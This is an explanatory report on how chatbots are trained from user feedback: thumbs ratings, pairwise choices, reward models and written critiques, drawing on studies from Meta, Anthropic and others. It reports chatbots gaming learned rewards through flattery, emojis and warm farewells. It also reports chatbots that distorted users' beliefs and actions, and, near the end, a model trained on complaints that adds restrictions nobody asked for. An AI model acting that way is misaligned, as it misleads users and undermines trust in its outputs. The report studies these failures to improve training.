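Nie and colleagues predicted whether users would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation, and used these predictions only to rank training examples for Meta's AI characters. They also tried predicting hearts, thumbs down and written feedback. In a small study, the predictions for thumbs up and continuing ranked versions of the model much as a reward model trained on annotators' choices did. But the team also found four biases that reinforcement learning could exploit.

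As described earlier, users tend to give a thumbs up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question that made it possible. Thumbs up also cluster at the ends of conversations, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the predictor favors flattery and pleasantries. This matches the farewells in the heart experiment, although that experiment used a different product and reaction. Nie and colleagues compare the predictor's bias to the sycophancy in ChatGPT that led OpenAI to withdraw an update.

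The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varies between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. If 90% of ratings are positive in one activity and 60% in another, a predictor could do fairly well by recognizing the activity and ignoring the quality of the answer. The fourth bias is similar, in that the predictors relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. A user who has been pleased for ten turns may give a thumbs up to a mediocre eleventh answer.

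These last two biases can make a predictor look better than it is. Han and colleagues' reward model scored a message with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. But the two messages usually came from different conversations, so some of that accuracy may come from recognizing happy users and popular topics. Reinforcement learning requires identifying the best of several answers to the same prompt, and the user's earlier mood is the same for all of them.

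Version 12 of the AI characters was a further reason for caution. On prompts from users, a reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for most successful versions. On prompts from internal testing, it did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people used the product, rose by 0.05%, but engagement depth, which measures how much they did with it if they used it at all, fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had also begun to use far more emojis.

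Version 12 shows that optimizing hard for a learned score can raise the score while the product gets worse. It doesn't show that thumbs are worse than other signals, because the reward model behind these figures had learned from annotators' choices. Thumbs are noisier than curated annotations, though, which gives training more errors to exploit. The predictions for thumbs up and continuing trended upward from version 7 to version 12, so they offered little warning of the failure.

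Nie and colleagues responded by aiming for reward-model win rates of about 60% and treating anything above 65% as a danger sign. The heart experiment also supports their decision to keep predicted thumbs out of the reward. Han and colleagues saw no obvious exploitation at a weight of 0.1 and considered it a healthy balance, but "bye" had already become almost three times as common at that weight. Both teams targeted what users reacted to or engaged with, so either system might not have served users' considered interests even without exploits.

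### Ratings before and after users act

Thumbs ratings of Claude provide evidence about users' considered interests. The data cover 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, 79.8% of them with a thumbs up. Users gave high ratings to conversations that risked distorting their actions, but low ratings once they had apparently acted. Sharma and colleagues found the same contrast for value judgments that weren't really the user's own. But users rated conversations involving false beliefs highly both before and after adopting those beliefs.

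A thumbs rating can record some harms once the user has noticed them. But a reward model learns from the ratings of the many users who were pleased with a draft message as well as the few who came back to complain about what happened after they sent it.

The study has several limits. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which answer pleased the user. Users didn't rate less directive versions of the same conversations, which they might have liked even more. The classifiers make mistakes, and all the data comes from one company's consumer product. Anthropic notes that people who leave ratings may not represent its other users, and that they probably rate especially good or bad conversations more often.

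The low ratings after regret also don't show how many users change their minds. The researchers could see regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so someone who regretted a message but never mentioned it would still count as satisfied.

The topic of a conversation may affect its rating. Users may give a thumbs down when code doesn't run, for example, while conversations about relationships contain fewer visible failures. But Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every domain, so differences between topics can't fully explain the high ratings. Differences within a topic still could, since people who want firm instructions may both ask for them and rate more generously.

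These conversations are also rare. In ordinary traffic, Anthropic found severe potential for false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. A company could watch its overall thumbs-up rate for months without noticing them. In the rated data, a company that tracked only thumbs would have seen steady improvement, with the share of thumbs up rising from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, even though conversations with moderate or severe risk also became more common. Better models may explain part of both trends, because as ordinary failures become rarer, personal conversations make up more of what users rate.

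### What retention can and can't prove

Despite these problems, companies have good reasons to collect thumbs ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that binary feedback is cheaper and faster to collect than comparisons, which makes it easier to hear from groups that existing datasets underrepresent. Users also rate answers in situations that no guideline anticipated. Han and colleagues argue that annotators' judgments reflect the priorities of the researchers who wrote their instructions, whereas users are reacting to answers meant for them. And a thumbs down often marks a real failure, such as code that doesn't run or a refusal of a harmless request. In those cases the user can see the problem immediately, and a developer can usually find the reason for the rating in the transcript.

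Supporters can also point to retention. Han and colleagues checked which reactions predicted whether new users of Meta's chatbot would still be active 8 to 14 days after first using it, controlling for several factors, including how many prompts users had sent on the first day and how often they had generated images. Hearts had the strongest positive correlation with retention, followed by thumbs up, and thumbs down had a negative one. This is evidence that the ratings aren't random, and it was one of the team's reasons for choosing hearts.

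But a correlation between users doesn't show that getting more hearts from the same users would bring them back. Suppose that 200 of a product's 1,000 new users are enthusiasts. Half of the enthusiasts leave a heart, and 80% return. Of the other 800 users, 10% leave a heart and 30% return. These return rates stay the same whatever the chatbot says. Among all the users who left a heart, 58% come back, compared with 36% of those who didn't. The company could double the number of hearts by making its chatbot say goodbye more warmly, but no more users would return. Controlling for first-day activity removes some of this effect, but two people who send the same number of prompts can still differ in how much they like the product.

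Training can also weaken the correlation. Before anyone optimized for hearts, a heart on a farewell often meant that a satisfying conversation had just ended. Once the chatbot says goodbye at random moments, that heart is weaker evidence of satisfaction. Han and colleagues report changes in hearts from their live test, but not changes in retention, so their results don't show whether return visits increased along with hearts.

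Even a proven effect on retention wouldn't show that thumbs ratings track users' considered interests. The users who adopted false beliefs from Claude gave it high ratings, and nothing suggests they would stop using it. For a better test, the company could randomly assign users to versions trained with different weights on thumbs, ask them weeks later whether they still endorse the advice they received, and check any facts they can't check themselves. If the version with more thumbs up also did better on those measures, the company would have evidence that thumbs track considered interests, at least at the weight tested.

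## Choosing between two answers

A job-seeker who would have given the encouraging answer a thumbs up on its own may prefer the more cautious one after seeing both, because it includes an option they hadn't thought of, asking for more time. Comparing answers can therefore give users information they lacked, and it also makes their feedback easier to analyze.

### From choices to scores

A reward model has to give every answer a score, but a pairwise choice only shows which of two answers won. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns choices into scores with one assumption about odds. Suppose users choose answer A over B with odds of 3 to 1, and B over C with odds of 2 to 1. The model assumes that they would choose A over C with odds of 6 to 1. If odds always multiply in this way, their logarithms add, so each answer can have a score u such that

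log [P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = u_A − u_B.

Solving for the probability gives the logistic function σ from the previous section:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B))) = σ(u_A − u_B).

If users prefer A to B 73% of the time, the gap in scores is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0. A gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 2 means that A wins 88% of the time.

To train a reward model, developers minimize the following loss for each choice:

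−log σ(u_chosen − u_rejected).

If the reward model already scores the chosen answer 1.0 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 and the update is small. If it scores the chosen answer 1.0 lower, the loss is 1.31 and the update is almost three times as large. DPO trains the chatbot directly with the same loss, replacing each score with β times the log-ratio r defined for KTO.

### What a comparison cancels and what it leaves

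The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so anything that raises both equally cancels out. A lenient user may give nine in ten answers a thumbs up, but that leniency doesn't favor either answer in a pair, and neither does an easy topic or a good mood. This solves a problem Meta's team had with thumbs, where a predictor could do well by recognizing happy users and popular activities.

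The two answers still differ, including in ways that have little to do with quality. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited back 530 people who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier for a dataset called PRISM. Each participant talked with four models without knowing which was which. Two of the models had learned from the earlier ratings, which the team had turned into preferred and rejected answers.

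When participants chose among four opening answers, each additional 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57. Participants also rewarded flattery, though less than substance. After adjusting for length, each extra point on a ten-point sycophancy scale, scored by an automatic grader, was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, compared with 4.88 points higher for each extra point for specific, tailored content. The models trained on the earlier preferences also wrote longer answers and scored half a point higher for sycophancy.

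People don't always prefer longer answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found no discernible difference in average length between preferred and rejected answers. But all the answers came from one small model and were limited to 128 tokens, which left little room for their lengths to differ.

Position affects people's choices less than an AI judge's. In *PRISM-X*, participants ranked the model listed last as best in 28.6% of trials, where chance would give 25%. When GPT-4o simulated the same participants, it ranked the model listed first as best in 44.9% of trials and the one listed last in only 7.2%. Randomizing the order keeps position effects from systematically favoring either answer, and is essential when an AI is the judge.

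The job-seeker also can't learn from a second answer whether the employer will keep its promises. Kirk and colleagues warn that the flattery and friendliness their participants rewarded could harm users over months or years, though their experiment didn't follow anyone that long.

### Both bad, or barely different

A comparison also discards useful information about what the two answers share. If both give a dangerous dose, the user can still prefer the clearer one, and the training data will show an ordinary win for that answer. A developer who wants to know whether either answer was acceptable has to ask separately, for example with a "both are bad" button.

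A choice also doesn't show how much the difference matters. The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a gap from how consistently people choose, but people can choose consistently even when the difference is minor. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) points out that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The model gives both improvements the same large gap.

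Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method based only on choices between answers can always find the model a developer would prefer. Suppose one candidate model corrects a medical error and another improves the wording of a different answer, so each wins one comparison. A developer who cares most about safety and one who cares most about style would have identical data, so no algorithm could give each of them the right model.

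One option is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. In one study, five annotators gave more than 25,000 such amounts and reported that each judgment took about 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts picked the preferred answer 51.6% of the time, against 51.1% for a model trained on choices alone. When comparisons were weighted by what annotators would pay, the rates were 56.7% and 52.8%. On purely stylistic differences, the model trained on amounts did worse, at 55.6% against 66.7%. Using the amounts therefore made the model weigh substance more and style less, but the gains were small and nobody paid real money. The researchers also divided each annotator's amounts by their spread, so that generous and thrifty annotators would count equally. After this adjustment, the amounts can show which questions matter most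 to one person, but not whether that person has more at stake than someone else.

### When users differ in ways the data doesn't show

The problem is worse when a reward model learns from many people at once. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't available to the reward model, such as their income, health or the instructions they were following. In their example, a chatbot for college applicants gets its feedback mostly from wealthy students, so it learns to leave out information about grants for poorer ones.

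They prove that standard training handles hidden context like an election under the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others. The reason is that the loss reaches its minimum when, for every answer a,

sum over b of σ(u_a − u_b) = sum over b of P(a over b).

The total wins predicted from the scores for each answer must equal its actual wins, so an answer with more wins needs a higher score. The proof assumes that there is plenty of data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

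Suppose three groups of users ask whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. The drug can cause serious bleeding in people who take blood thinners. The chatbot can give a brief yes, a friendly yes, or a yes with a warning about blood thinners, and the numbers show what each answer is worth to each group:

| Group | Share of users | Brief yes | Friendly yes | Yes with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
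| Healthy and in a hurry | 50% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Healthy and chatty | 40% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Taking blood thinners | 10% | −30 | −30 | 3 |
| Average value | | −0.7 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Average share of wins | | 72.5% | 67.5% | 10% |

The warning has the highest average value but comes last by a wide margin in the ranking from users' choices. Collecting more choices wouldn't help, because every user would make the same choices if the harm were −1 instead of −30. In that case, the brief answer would have the highest average value, at 2.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that choices alone can't always reveal which answer is best on average. They add that the ranking does match average value if people's disagreements amount to the same random noise for every answer.

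The Borda count also differs from simple majority rule. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), five people choose a color. Three prefer blue to red and red to green, while two prefer red to green and green to blue. Red gets seven pairwise wins to blue's six, so the paper concludes that training would favor red even though most of the group likes blue best. A chatbot trained this way could learn to give answers that few people love but few rank last.

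*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how large this loss can be, using the ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value a training method delivers in the worst case. The ratio depends on β, which here measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one answer fully and the other not at all chooses correctly 99.3% of the time. Even then, any method that gets one choice per user can fall short of the best average by a factor of about 2.5. Standard training can do worse, but the ratio is at most about 6.4 if the method is free to pick the highest-scoring answer. With the usual limit on drifting from the starting model, that guarantee disappears, and the worst case grows exponentially with β. These are worst cases for specially constructed populations, so typical losses may be much smaller.

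Gölz and colleagues show that a different method, Nash learning, achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a way of answering that no permitted alternative would beat on average in head-to-head choices. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits Hollender and Kraiczy with another proposal, which changes the weights in the Bradley-Terry loss so that the ranking respects majority preferences. Because 90% of users prefer the brief answer to the warning, neither method would help the people taking blood thinners, and protecting them requires information that the choices don't contain.

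The simplest remedy is to put the missing context into the conversation. If the chatbot asks about other medicines first, the reward model can learn that the warning matters only for some users. Where that isn't practical, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training a reward model to output a range of possible scores for each answer, then judging the answer by the low end of its range. They tested this on data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, with no label showing which criterion applied. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The cautious version did so 13.4% of the time and was only two percentage points less accurate at judging helpfulness. However, a cautious rule can also let a few people with extreme views block good answers.

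### Choices compared with ratings

A graded rating, such as a score from 1 to 7, can show that both answers are bad or that one is much better. But unlike a choice between two answers, a rating depends on how lenient the person is, and people may find it hard to say what a 5 means. Lambert describes a common compromise in which annotators choose an answer and also mark how strongly they prefer it on a five- or eight-point scale.

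Bansal and colleagues collected both ratings and choices for 500 pairs of answers, and the two formats disagreed on 59.4% of them. Most of these disagreements involved a tie, as when two answers both received a 6 but an annotator still chose one. The formats produced opposite winners for about 14% of all pairs, or a third of the pairs for which both produced a winner. Some of this disagreement is noise, since one annotator's choices matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when one side called a tie.

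The evaluation format also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues had reward models pick the best of 64 answers and compared those picks with an older OpenAI model's answers. When people judged by choosing, the reward model trained on choices improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the improvements were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively. A company that trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate its progress.

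Those answers came from a weak model by today's standards, but *PRISM-X* found a milder version of the same inconsistency in 2025. Participants rated and ranked the same four conversations in one sitting, and their highest-rated model was also their top-ranked one in 68.8% of trials. Averaged over about 2,000 trials, however, ratings and rankings put the four models in the same order. The format may therefore matter little for choosing between models if there are enough judgments, but it matters more for training, where each judgment is a label. Ratings also showed a small difference between the two best models that first-place rankings missed.

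The original PRISM data lets researchers compare several kinds of feedback from the same people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants rated up to four opening answers on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the underlying score of 1 to 100. The team chose scores over rankings because scores can be converted into rankings, but not the reverse. They accepted that scores are noisier and harder to compare between people.

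After each conversation, participants rated their favorite model on attributes such as factuality and fluency, said how much each attribute had influenced their choice, and wrote an average of 29 words about what was good, bad or missing. A model's rating on an attribute correlated strongly with how much participants said that attribute had mattered. Both correlated only weakly with the priorities participants had stated before the conversations. People's priorities may depend on the topic, or people may like an answer as a whole and then rate it highly on every attribute. Attribute ratings can help a developer find faults, but they aren't a reliable record of why someone chose an answer.

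PRISM also links every rating to a profile of the participant, which provides some of the context that anonymous choices lack. Preferences differed greatly between participants. Even the most popular model among US participants had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite when shown with three randomly chosen others.

### Interrupting users to ask

Products occasionally show users two answers instead of one and have them choose. ChatGPT does this with the question "Which response do you prefer?", and Google's *feedback policies* describe a similar feature in Google AI Studio. Because the company decides when to ask, it can sample conversations at random instead of waiting for users with strong feelings to click thumbs up or thumbs down.

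Comparing two answers takes the user's time and attention. At a typical reading speed, an extra answer of 300 words takes more than a minute to read. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, a user complains that the prompts interrupt detailed work and squeeze long answers into narrow columns. *Stupid Feature* describes having to choose between two wrong answers, or between two that were practically identical. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, another user reports deleting the chat whenever the prompt appears.

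Three complaints don't show how common these reactions are. A company could find out by showing the prompt to a random half of eligible users and comparing how many in each half abandon their task or come back the next day.

Impatient users also skew the data. Suppose 30% of users click at random to dismiss the prompt, while the rest prefer A 73% of the time. A's recorded win rate falls to 66%, and the gap in scores shrinks from 1.0 to 0.67. Random clicks won't reverse the result, but they make the answers look more alike than they are, especially in long conversations if that is where people stop reading. A skip button would remove many of these clicks, and a "both are bad" button would let users report that both answers are wrong.

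### Correcting for style

Public comparison sites avoid the interruption because people visit them to compare models. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to these choices and ranks the AI models by the resulting scores. In August 2024, its operators published a method for separating style from substance.

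The usual way to make such a correction is to add style to the equation:

P(A over B) = σ(u_A − u_B + γd),

where d is the difference in a feature such as length, and γ is the effect of that feature, estimated from all the choices together. Suppose A wins 73% of the time and its answers are 200 characters longer. Taking the effect of length in *PRISM-X* at face value, γ is log 1.57, or 0.45 per 100 characters. Length then accounts for 0.90 of the 1.0 gap. With answers of equal length, A would win only about 52% of the time.

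When Kirk and colleagues adjusted their own results in this way, the advantage of the model trained on everyone's pooled preferences shrank sharply, but the model that had also learned each participant's preferences kept a significant lead. A third model, which received a description of the participant in its instructions, had done worse than the generic model, and its shorter answers explained much of the gap.

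Developers can also control style before anyone chooses. The PRISM team told its models to stay under 50 words, and Nie and colleagues used differences in length and emoji count to filter the pairs that trained their reward model. They also tracked whether phrases such as "I feel like" appeared more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, to catch verbal habits before training amplified them.

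All these corrections risk removing something users value. The answer that tells the job-seeker to get the remote-work policy in writing is longer because it contains more advice, and correcting for length would remove part of that benefit as if it were padding. Corrections also miss any quality that nobody measures. A developer could add an automatic sycophancy score to the equation, but would still have to decide how much of users' liking for warmth to discount. Users' choices don't show the right amount, because a user who picks the kinder answer may be enjoying flattery or may have needed encouragement.

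Even with style corrected and no vote rigging, a leaderboard still combines the choices of people who want different things. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena's ranking is in effect a Borda count, so the top model may not be the most useful one on average. The ranking also depends on which models the site pairs most often, and Chatbot Arena selects new and highly ranked models more often. When the PRISM team applied one ranking method to its own data and Chatbot Arena's, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse with PRISM's participants than with Chatbot Arena's visitors. PRISM's participants had often discussed values and controversies, while Chatbot Arena's visitors brought more coding and other practical tasks.

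## Written critiques and corrections

Free text can explain what was wrong with an answer and sometimes how to fix it, which a choice between two answers doesn't. But a training algorithm can't use a written complaint directly. Developers first have to convert it into a form such as a better answer or a score, and the conversion can lose much of what the user meant.

### Asked for or volunteered

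A company that requests written critiques can ask everyone the same question and knows which answer each comment is about. Corrections that users make during a conversation are harder to use because nothing marks them as feedback and users mix their complaints with new requests, although users have good reason to make these corrections specific.

Developers therefore have to find corrections before they can use them. Liu and colleagues read 109 conversations and labeled every user message after the first for praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for clarification. GPT-4o-mini, given the same task, found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. It is a small model from 2024, so current models probably miss less.

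### One missing condition, three levels of detail

Suppose a user asks how to clear inactive accounts out of a company's database. The correct command is

DELETE FROM users WHERE status = 'inactive'

but the chatbot stops after "users". Without the condition, the command deletes every account.

The user could reply "wrong", which gives the chatbot no more information than a thumbs down. "This deletes everything" identifies the problem but leaves the chatbot to work out the fix, while "Add the condition that the status is inactive" provides the fix.

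This command is an example from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, a September 2026 paper by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend. The team took good answers to 500 difficult requests and had a model damage each one in four ways, such as leaving out a crucial detail or swapping cause and effect. The same model wrote a short user complaint at each level of detail. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to repair the answers, and an automatic judge counted the successes:

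| Feedback the model received | Repaired by Gemini 3 Flash | Repaired by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The large model could find most of the errors by looking again, so the complaint added little. The small model gained most when the user supplied the fix. A vague complaint can also make results worse. A bare "wrong" lowered Gemini's success on swapped causes and effects from 84.8% to 79.6%, perhaps because the model changed something that had been right. For omissions like the missing condition, the same complaint raised success from 84.0% to 90.2%.

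These complaints were always correct, because the model that wrote them was describing damage it had introduced itself. Real users make mistakes, and their complaints are harder to interpret.

The experiment also changed only the current answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between feedback that improves a single episode and feedback that changes the model's weights. Unless the company trains on the complaint, the next person who asks about inactive accounts may get the same dangerous command. The survey orders training methods by how much they compress the critique, from keeping the full text to reducing it to one number.

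### Imitating a rewrite

An early method is to turn the critique into a better answer and train the model to copy it:

1. A model reads the request, the faulty answer and the critique, and writes a new answer.
2. The developer discards rewrites that ignore the critique or introduce new errors.
3. The developer pairs each remaining rewrite with the original request, and removes the critique and the faulty answer.
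4. The developer fine-tunes the model to give the rewrite in reply to the request alone.

Removing the critique makes the lesson general, so the model learns to include the condition before anybody complains. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues took a similar approach in 2023, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) lists their work among the forerunners of its method.

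Fine-tuning on a rewrite trains the model to copy all of it, including any cheerful introduction the rewriting model added. The fine-tuning data leaves out the faulty command, so the model gets no direct signal about what to avoid.

The rewriting step is essential because the answers in conversation logs are often poor. Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on the original answers from a set of conversations in which users had often complained. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a language model judges the answers, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Older and weaker models had written many of the training answers, which probably explains much of the drop.

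### Preferring the rewrite to the original

The developer can also pair the faulty answer with the rewrite, marking the faulty answer as rejected and the rewrite as preferred. DPO then trains the model on the pair with the loss described for pairwise choices. If the rewrite only adds the missing condition, the words "DELETE FROM users" contribute equally to both scores and cancel out, so the update concentrates on what comes next.

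*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) built a dataset of this kind from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT models and people who shared their logs in return for free access. GPT-4 checked 148,715 conversations for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. About 12.8% contained feedback. GPT-4 then summarized what each user wanted, for example concise and direct answers, and wrote a new answer with that summary in its instructions. This produced 20,281 pairs.

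Training on these pairs helped, but much of the benefit came from GPT-4's writing rather than the users' complaints. Phi 3, a small model, improved from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length. It reached 32.5% when trained on pairs that GPT-4 had written and ranked without user feedback. Qwen 2, another small model, did slightly better without user feedback, at 40.6% against 39.4%. User feedback made more difference when Qwen 2 wrote both answers in each pair. It then reached 42.6% with user feedback, compared with 38.3% when GPT-4 ranked the answers without it.

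Meta's version makes the critique's contribution easier to isolate. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. The researchers used WildChat users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama 3.1 8B, the model they were training. When a user had retried a request with feedback, Llama used the feedback to revise its own answer, and the original and revision became a DPO pair. A control version was the same except that Llama wrote its second answer from scratch, without seeing the first answer or the feedback.

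| Model | Win rate against ChatGPT's original answers | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3% |
| Trained on answers written from scratch | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0% |
| Trained on rewrites guided by users | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2% |

For the win rates in the first column, an automatic judge used each user's earlier conversations to try to predict which answer that user would prefer. On this test, the users' complaints added 5.7 points to what the model gained from the rest of the procedure. They added about one point or less on the two standard benchmarks, where the judge had no information about the user. The users had been complaining about ChatGPT's answers, so some complaints may not have fitted the Llama answers they were paired with.

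Most of the gain depended on filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded low-quality prompts and any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. Training on user-guided rewrites improved the model by 23.4 points on the user-based test with these filters, but by only 2.5 points without them.

The team also tested feedback on mathematics. Simulated users pointed to a faulty step without correcting it, in comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on solutions rewritten in response to these comments raised the model's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The experiment had no control that rewrote the solutions without the comments, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the feedback.

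### Reducing the text to a score

To train a reward model, a developer can convert each complaint into a number. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort WildChat users' follow-up messages into four grades: explicit rejection (1), error correction (2), positive engagement (3) and explicit satisfaction (4). Dropping messages with no clear verdict left 186,000 examples.

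The grades have an order, but the steps between them aren't necessarily equal. The reward model therefore learns to answer three yes-or-no questions about each answer: whether its grade y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Training minimizes the sum of the cross-entropy losses on these three predictions. The final score is

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3).

If the three probabilities for an answer are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, it scores 2.4.

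This conversion discards most of a critique's content. "Wrong" would probably count as a rejection and "add the condition" as an error correction, so the reward model would learn that the database answer was bad or fairly bad. It would need many other examples to learn that the missing condition was the reason. But it can score answers that nobody has criticized, which a collection of rewrites can't do.

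Before the text is converted, developers can use it to check whether a complaint was fair. Peng and colleagues found 572 cases, about 0.3% of the data, in which the chatbot had rightly refused a request and the user had objected, and they corrected the labels. With the corrected labels, the smaller of their two reward models scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5%. But it scored a helpful answer above a needless refusal only 72.0% of the time, down from 97.0%.

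The grade for positive engagement is more doubtful. Peng and colleagues count relevant follow-up questions as a sign that the user liked the answer. But incomplete answers also prompt follow-up questions, so this label has the same flaw as engagement metrics.

The larger version of the resulting reward model chose correctly 69.7% of the time on a benchmark that tests whether reward models can pick out factual answers despite misleading style. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On an older, easier benchmark, the larger version did worse than seven of the eight. To test the reward model in training, the team had Llama 3.1 8B write eight answers to each prompt and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair for DPO. Llama's average across six benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 62.6%. With pairs prepared in advance, it reached only 58.6%, possibly because the model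 changed during training and the prepared answers no longer resembled its own.

### Distilling the critique into the model

Kleine Buening and colleagues train a chatbot on written complaints without using rewrites or scores. A chatbot can often improve an answer when given the complaint, so their method trains the model to respond without the complaint more as it would with it. This is a form of distillation, which trains one model to match another's probabilities. Here, the teacher is the same model with the complaint included in its input.

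The developer runs the model over the logged answer twice. The first time, it sees only the conversation x that led up to the answer. The second time, it also sees the user's follow-up o, with an instruction to let this future message guide its answer. For each token y_i of the answer, given the earlier tokens y_<i, the developer calculates

A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i).

Training makes the token more likely if A_i is positive, meaning the follow-up made the token look better, and less likely if A_i is negative.

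Suppose that after "DELETE FROM users" the model gives a 60% probability to a semicolon, which would end the command. With the critique "this deletes everything" in its context, it gives the semicolon only 5%. Then A is log(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5, so training makes the semicolon much less likely there. The critique hardly changes the probability of "DELETE", so training has little effect on that word, whereas a thumbs down would have made both less likely.

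This calculation looks only at the tokens in the logged answer. A fuller version compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so it also raises the probability of "WHERE" directly. Its loss is

sum over i of KL( π(· | x, y_<i) ‖ π(· | x, o, y_<i) ),

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The developer treats the probabilities with the follow-up as a fixed target during each update. The two versions push the weights in the same direction on average, and Kleine Buening and colleagues used the simpler one.

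One benefit is that irrelevant messages have little effect. In one example, a user asked for an email to a teammate and then asked for 27 times 4, and A was close to zero for every token in the email. When the second message asked for a more formal email, A had large negative values for words such as "Hey" and "Quick".

The team trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, without using the dataset's rewritten answers. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. When trained instead on a random sample of WildChat conversations, which contain less feedback, it reached 50.7% and 84.5% but got slightly worse at difficult mathematics and coding. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 on those difficult tasks. The other two models gained 1.4 points or less on AlpacaEval. The method can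 teach a model only what it can already do after reading the complaint, so a model that misunderstands complaints learns little from them.

The method also adapts a model quickly to one user. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's preferences reversed, the model adapted to the new ones.

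Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealized assumptions, their method maximizes the reward implied by the user's messages. That reward reflects what the user wanted when writing the follow-up. For example, a user who asks for reassurance about a changing mole will teach the model to reassure, even if a doctor would later disagree.

### Does the critique add anything?

Liu and colleagues tested whether models learn more from the content of a complaint than from its mere existence. They took answers that had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements, one guided by the complaint and one from scratch. They then fine-tuned two models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set of replacements and had GPT-4 score them on new questions:

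| Source of conversations | Model | MT-Bench: from scratch | MT-Bench: with complaint | WildBench: from scratch | WildBench: with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena's site | Vicuna-7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| Chatbot Arena's site | Mistral-7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| WildChat | Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildChat | Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

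Complaints helped in three of the four cases on MT-Bench, which consists of 80 short questions that researchers wrote. On WildBench, which consists of longer, more complex requests from real users, complaints hurt in every case, and in one case severely.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants, while training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The training data pairs the original request with a vegan recipe and leaves out the complaint. A model trained on many such pairs may start adding restrictions nobody asked for.

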